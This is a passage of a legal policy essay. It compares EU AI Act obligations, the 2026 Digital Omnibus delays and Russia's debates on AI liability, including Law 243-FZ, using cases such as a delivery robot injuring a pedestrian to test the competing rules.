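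The authors also proposed that people should be able to refuse to have their data used in training. They noted that some companies already offered this voluntarily, such as Stability AI, which accepted requests from creators to remove their work. The Act gives a narrower right, requiring providers to respect reservations that copyright holders make under a 2019 EU directive. This helps a photographer who has reserved the rights to her pictures, but not the people in them, who have to rely on data protection law.

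A related dispute concerned how much companies must disclose about their training data. The authors called this the most controversial requirement and said it needed to balance supporting creators with developing the technology. Lawmakers decided that companies must publish a summary of the training content but do not have to publish the data itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary template confirms that companies must use it.

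The authors pointed out that the draft Act allowed outside testing only in regulatory sandboxes. They wanted the law to require access for researchers, so that independent experts could find dangers early. The final Act does not require this. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but researchers cannot demand access themselves.

The paper calls for additional requirements for open release, in which anyone can download and modify a model. It discusses a system of graduated access that would prohibit open release of market-leading models because of the danger of misuse. This would make its proposal on researcher access more important, since scholars could no longer download the strongest models. The EU did not ban open release. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under Recital 104 of the AI Act, an open licence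 is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. A company may release even a very powerful model openly if it meets the same safety duties as its competitors.

### From adoption to the Digital Omnibus

Kuteynikov and Izhaev reported that EU politicians expected to approve the Act by the end of 2023, and that it would apply two years after approval. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and is applying it in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

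The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the sensitive areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. As a result, there is still no practical evidence on the authors' claim that a narrow high-risk group and internal checks help innovation.

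The Omnibus supports their claim that risk groups become outdated quickly, because lawmakers had to amend the list of prohibited practices about two years after adopting it. The amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses by itself, but a new prohibition needs full legislation.

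These bans are also more precise than the one on subliminal techniques. A provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The second condition matters for general-purpose systems because their providers rarely intend any one use.

A similar difficulty arises when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems focus on the provider's intended purpose. Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if other materials, such as advertising, promote them. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page on the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

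The Omnibus departs from the authors' life-cycle approach on one point. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If the software firm first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, private employers could keep buying and using that version for years outside the high-risk rules.

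## Liability for harm caused by AI and Russia's new rules

Most duties in the EU AI Act are meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays after an AI system has hurt someone. In a 2024 article, Izhaev and Kuteynikov examined Russian liability law for harm outside any contract, such as a drone falling on a passer-by.

The article argues that victims will struggle to get compensation because many companies can contribute to one system, and the black box problem makes it hard to prove which of them caused the harm. It cites interviews with 27 engineers and researchers in the AI industry, who often thought that following their organization's guidelines on responsible AI was somebody else's job. However, the Russian government held in its 2020 Concept that the technology did not yet call for radical changes to liability law.

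### Who pays under Russian law

Without special rules for AI, Russian courts apply the Civil Code. Under Article 1064, whoever causes harm must pay for it unless they prove that they were not at fault. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but still has to show that the defendant caused the harm.

Article 1079 is stricter. The owner of a "source of increased danger", such as a car or explosives, must pay regardless of fault, unless force majeure or the victim's intent caused the harm. In 2010 the Supreme Court told judges to include any activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. Izhaev and Kuteynikov think that driverless cars, drones and surgical robots could qualify, with courts deciding case by case.

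Under Article 1096, the victim can claim from either the seller or the manufacturer of a defective product, again regardless of fault. The authors support this rule, but they don't mention that Article 1095 limits strict liability for defects to goods and services bought for consumer purposes, so the rule doesn't cover a product that a company buys for its business.

Companies testing AI under an experimental legal regime also face insurance requirements. A December 2023 bill, which became law in July 2024, required each regime's program to set conditions for liability insurance, including a minimum sum.

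### Owners or developers

Several Russian scholars want Article 1079 to be the usual rule for AI. V. A. Laptev argued in 2019 that AI systems are sources of increased danger and that their owners should generally pay for the harm. Yuliya Kharitonova and two co-authors called this the most logical solution in 2022. N. N. Apostolova would apply the article where nobody intended the harm.

An example in the 2022 monograph shows why strict liability is attractive. A power company lets an AI system run a dam, and the system opens the emergency gates and floods thousands of homes. Investigators may never find out whether the cause was a programming error, a faulty sensor, bad training or outside interference. Under strict liability, the householders can still claim compensation from the power company.

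Izhaev and Kuteynikov reply that Article 1079 should not cover all AI systems, because many, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can do little harm. They also object to making owners liable for harm caused by the dangerous ones. In their view, an owner is just a user, because safety depends far more on the developer. They argue that if owners cannot make a system safer, making them pay for harm will discourage them from buying AI systems and hold back the industry without preventing accidents.

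This argument works better for a family with a household robot than for a business. A delivery company decides where and when its robots go and whether to repair a damaged sensor. Strict liability could also discourage developers, who would pass some of the cost on to buyers. The authors expect safer products and reliable compensation to increase demand but have no figures to support this.

Their own proposal bases liability on a system's risk. Developers of high-risk and unacceptable-risk systems would be strictly liable, and developers of unacceptable-risk systems would also face any penalty for building something illegal. For low-risk systems, the party at fault would pay.

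Kuteynikov had held a different view two years earlier in the monograph, where he and his co-authors rejected fault-based liability for AI because fault is so hard to establish. They wanted strict liability for whoever had the most control over the system, usually the operator maintaining its software and data. They saw a first step in the draft rules for Yandex's driverless cars, under which the operator would pay for harm caused by faulty routing or dispatching.

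The 2024 rule is simpler for victims because they would not have to work out who had the most control, but the older rule was fairer to a developer whose customer caused the accident.

### A delivery robot under both sets of rules

Suppose a courier company buys a delivery robot, which swerves on the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist.

Under present law, the pedestrian would probably sue the courier company. If the court treats the robot as a source of increased danger, the company must pay even if it looked after the robot perfectly. If the court decides that a small, slow robot is not dangerous enough to count as one, Article 1064 applies, and the company can avoid paying by proving that it did nothing wrong. She could then sue the developer, but she would have to show that its software caused the accident. The rule on defects would probably not help her, since the courier company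 bought the robot for its business.

Under the 2024 proposal, the outcome depends on the robot's risk group. If the robot is high-risk, the developer pays, and the pedestrian doesn't need to know what went wrong inside it. This improves her position if the developer is solvent and within reach of a Russian court.

If the robot is low-risk, she can claim only from someone who was at fault. She could then be worse off than she is today. Under Article 1079, a court that considers the robot dangerous can now make the courier company pay even if it was not at fault. She might lose that claim, because the proposed scheme is an alternative to Article 1079.

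The proposal also produces an odd result. If the courier company kept using a high-risk robot after its front sensor broke, the developer would have to pay for the company's carelessness. The paper does not address whether the developer could recover the money.

### Gaps in the proposal

Izhaev and Kuteynikov leave the risk classification to a later study, saying only that it should take account of autonomy and field of use. This is a serious gap because the classification determines who pays for harm. Until it exists, neither the pedestrian nor the robot's developer can tell which rule applies.

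Liability rules also need to specify which kinds of harm count. A broken wrist is clearly harm, but not getting a job is less clear, because even a hiring tool that works perfectly rejects most applicants. If the tool's developer is strictly liable, the rules need a further test to distinguish applicants who were wronged from those who were merely rejected.

The authors treat foundation models as low-risk by default. A model becomes high-risk if someone adapts it for a high-risk product, and strict liability could then fall on the model's developer or the company that adapted it, "depending on the specific circumstances". They don't say which circumstances. If one company trained the robot's vision model and another adapted it for use on pavements, each could blame the other, and the pedestrian would again have to work out whom to sue.

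The default also fits badly with the authors' 2023 article, which called for stricter rules for the most advanced systems. The two positions are compatible if the stricter rules cover only safety checks before release. But if a very capable model does harm directly, without anyone building a high-risk product on it, the victim would have to rely on fault-based liability.

Even the fault rule is unclear. The authors first say that victims can establish fault relatively easily because Russian law presumes it, but in their conclusions they say that fault and its causal link to the harm must be proved. If victims had to prove fault, they would be worse off than under Article 1064.

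### The EU's liability rules

The EU also places strict liability on the producer, but only for defects. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under this directive, the pedestrian would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the court would presume the defect or the causal link, as long as she showed that it was likely.

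The authors' rule for high-risk systems is tougher on developers because it does not require a defect. If the pedestrian stepped in front of a robot that braked as fast as it could, the developer would apparently still pay.

The directive does more to address cases where several companies are involved. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer. Russia could add similar rules to the authors' scheme without changing its basic idea.

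The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for business property and data. It does not cover the loss of a job or a loan. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made some claims for such losses easier. The proposal kept fault as the basis of liability but would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Such claims still depend mostly on national law.

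### What the authors recommended for Russia

The monograph's recommendations go beyond liability. Kuteynikov and his co-authors thought face recognition needed the most urgent action. Two Russian rights groups had reported that it was in use in 13 regions. The authors proposed banning remote biometric identification until Russia had decided, after public discussion, when and where the authorities could use it. They also wanted a law against social scoring, although no Russian authority had openly announced plans for it.

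To help developers, they suggested creating a legal category for anonymous data. Companies could then train systems on this data without following the rules for personal data.

They also proposed transparency rules for the period after 2025. AI systems would keep automatic logs, developers would publish basic information about each system, and a state body would carry out regular audits. Their proposed ban on training data that reveals people's sex, age, ethnicity or political views could backfire. A hiring model can still infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as career breaks, and testers need to know applicants' sex to find out whether the model discriminates.

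In 2023 Kuteynikov and Izhaev wrote that the principles in Russia's policy documents largely matched those of the draft EU AI Act. Such principles are general enough that governments with very different laws can share them. Russia's first AI statute came three years later and has little in common with the EU Act.

### Law 243-FZ

Russia's digital ministry began with a broader plan. Its March 2026 draft set separate duties for model developers, system operators, service owners and users, according to the law firm KKMP. A company that built a product on another firm's model through an API would have counted as an operator. Alexander Zhuravlev, a lawyer who helped develop the rules, told Kommersant in May that the owner of a service would not be liable if a user broke the law with it.

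The presidential council on civil legislation criticized the draft, and parliament adopted a much narrower text. In *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Denuo describes this text as a framework that acts mainly as an incentive to developers.

The president signed it as Law 243-FZ on 26 July 2026, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. It covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters. The EU's rules for general-purpose models start at roughly the same size. The Russian law does not cover a simple program for scoring borrowers or a delivery robot that runs on a small, specialized model.

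sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports that the law defines AI as technology that simulates human cognitive functions. The law keeps this idea from the 2019 strategy, though the idea looks weak by the monograph's test.

The law creates two special categories, sovereign and national models, rather than sorting models by risk. Only a Russian company may develop either kind, and it must process the data in Russia and show that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence.

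In return, these developers get state support and may train on copyrighted works without permission under certain conditions. The government can also restrict sensitive areas, such as state information systems, to sovereign or national models. Other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 could stay until September 2032 if their data remain in Russia.

The duties to ensure safety and keep technical documentation, which take effect in March 2027, apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, according to an August 2026 article on the programmers' site LINUX.ORG.RU. A company can therefore avoid them by not applying for either status, however powerful its model is. The government can keep models without either status out of sensitive areas, but it does not have to, and outside those areas their developers would have no safety duties under this law. In the EU, all providers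 of general-purpose models have some duties.

The law barely addresses who compensates victims. According to sl.legal, anyone who breaks the law will be liable, but the authorities have not yet introduced specific measures or penalties. In June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that lawmakers had left responsibility for the results of neural networks to later subordinate acts. For now, the injured pedestrian has the same claims as in 2024. Subordinate acts cannot override the Civil Code, so shifting strict liability from owners to developers would still require a federal law.

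Under Law 243-FZ, a company that modifies a large model counts as a developer, according to LINUX.ORG.RU. If a future liability statute used the same definition, the company that adapted the vision model for the robot could not argue that only the original developer was responsible.

### Decrees, a new draft and the debate about Europe

Much of the law depends on government decrees. One draft would put the digital ministry in charge of AI safety, at a cost of 3 billion rubles, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). In October the ministry said it was preparing six decrees. An expert told Business FM in late November that the ministry's new rules could slow Russian models with bureaucratic obstacles.

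An expert draft law "on the safe use of AI systems", published in October, has no legal force but comes closer to what Kuteynikov and his co-authors wanted. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government newspaper, it would set requirements for producers and operators and divide responsibility for errors between them and others. It would also create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in some cases and require a human to review significant decisions. That review would help the woman whose bank's program refused her a loan, since the reviewer could spot the mistake in her credit file.

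There is no agreement on who should be liable. In September the Prosecutor General's Office proposed separating the responsibilities of the developer, the organization that introduces a system and the person who uses its output, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. Denis Astafyev, a financial technology entrepreneur, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that an error can arise when a system is developed, introduced or used, and that blaming the developer automatically would be wrong. Like the authors, he supports stricter requirements for riskier uses, but he disagrees with their rule on developers.

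Others still focus on owners. Experts at a conference in Kazan proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems, according to a November headline from Garant, a legal information company. Insurance would partly answer the authors' third objection, because an owner would pay a predictable premium instead of risking a ruinous claim. It would do less to make AI systems safer unless insurers charged more for dangerous ones.

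Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm*, compares Russian and European law and proposes subsidiary liability, in which one party pays if another cannot or does not. This could help the pedestrian if the robot's developer had gone bankrupt. Kuteynikov and his co-authors had considered a form of it in the monograph, comparing it to parents' responsibility for their children. In their version, the AI system itself would pay first, so it would need some legal personality. They saw no current need for this because it best suits general AI, which they did not expect in the short or medium term. A rule under which the developer pays first and the owner second could be adopted before general AI exists.

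Russian lawyers also disagree about how far to follow the EU. Izhaev and Kuteynikov support the EU's basic idea of matching rules to risk, and they cite Britain and Canada as other examples. Neither country is strong evidence that the European model is spreading, because Britain chose not to classify AI systems as the EU does and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.

Kharitonova, who favors owner liability, thinks it is too early to write principles for AI into law while the technology is developing so quickly. Zhuravlev thinks legislation is necessary because disputes over AI are already reaching the courts. He wants Russia to study foreign rules and choose its own approach.

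Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the cybersecurity group InfoWatch, complained to Business FM in July that the Russian law was originally supposed to limit the risks of AI, but that the revised text only prescribed using it.
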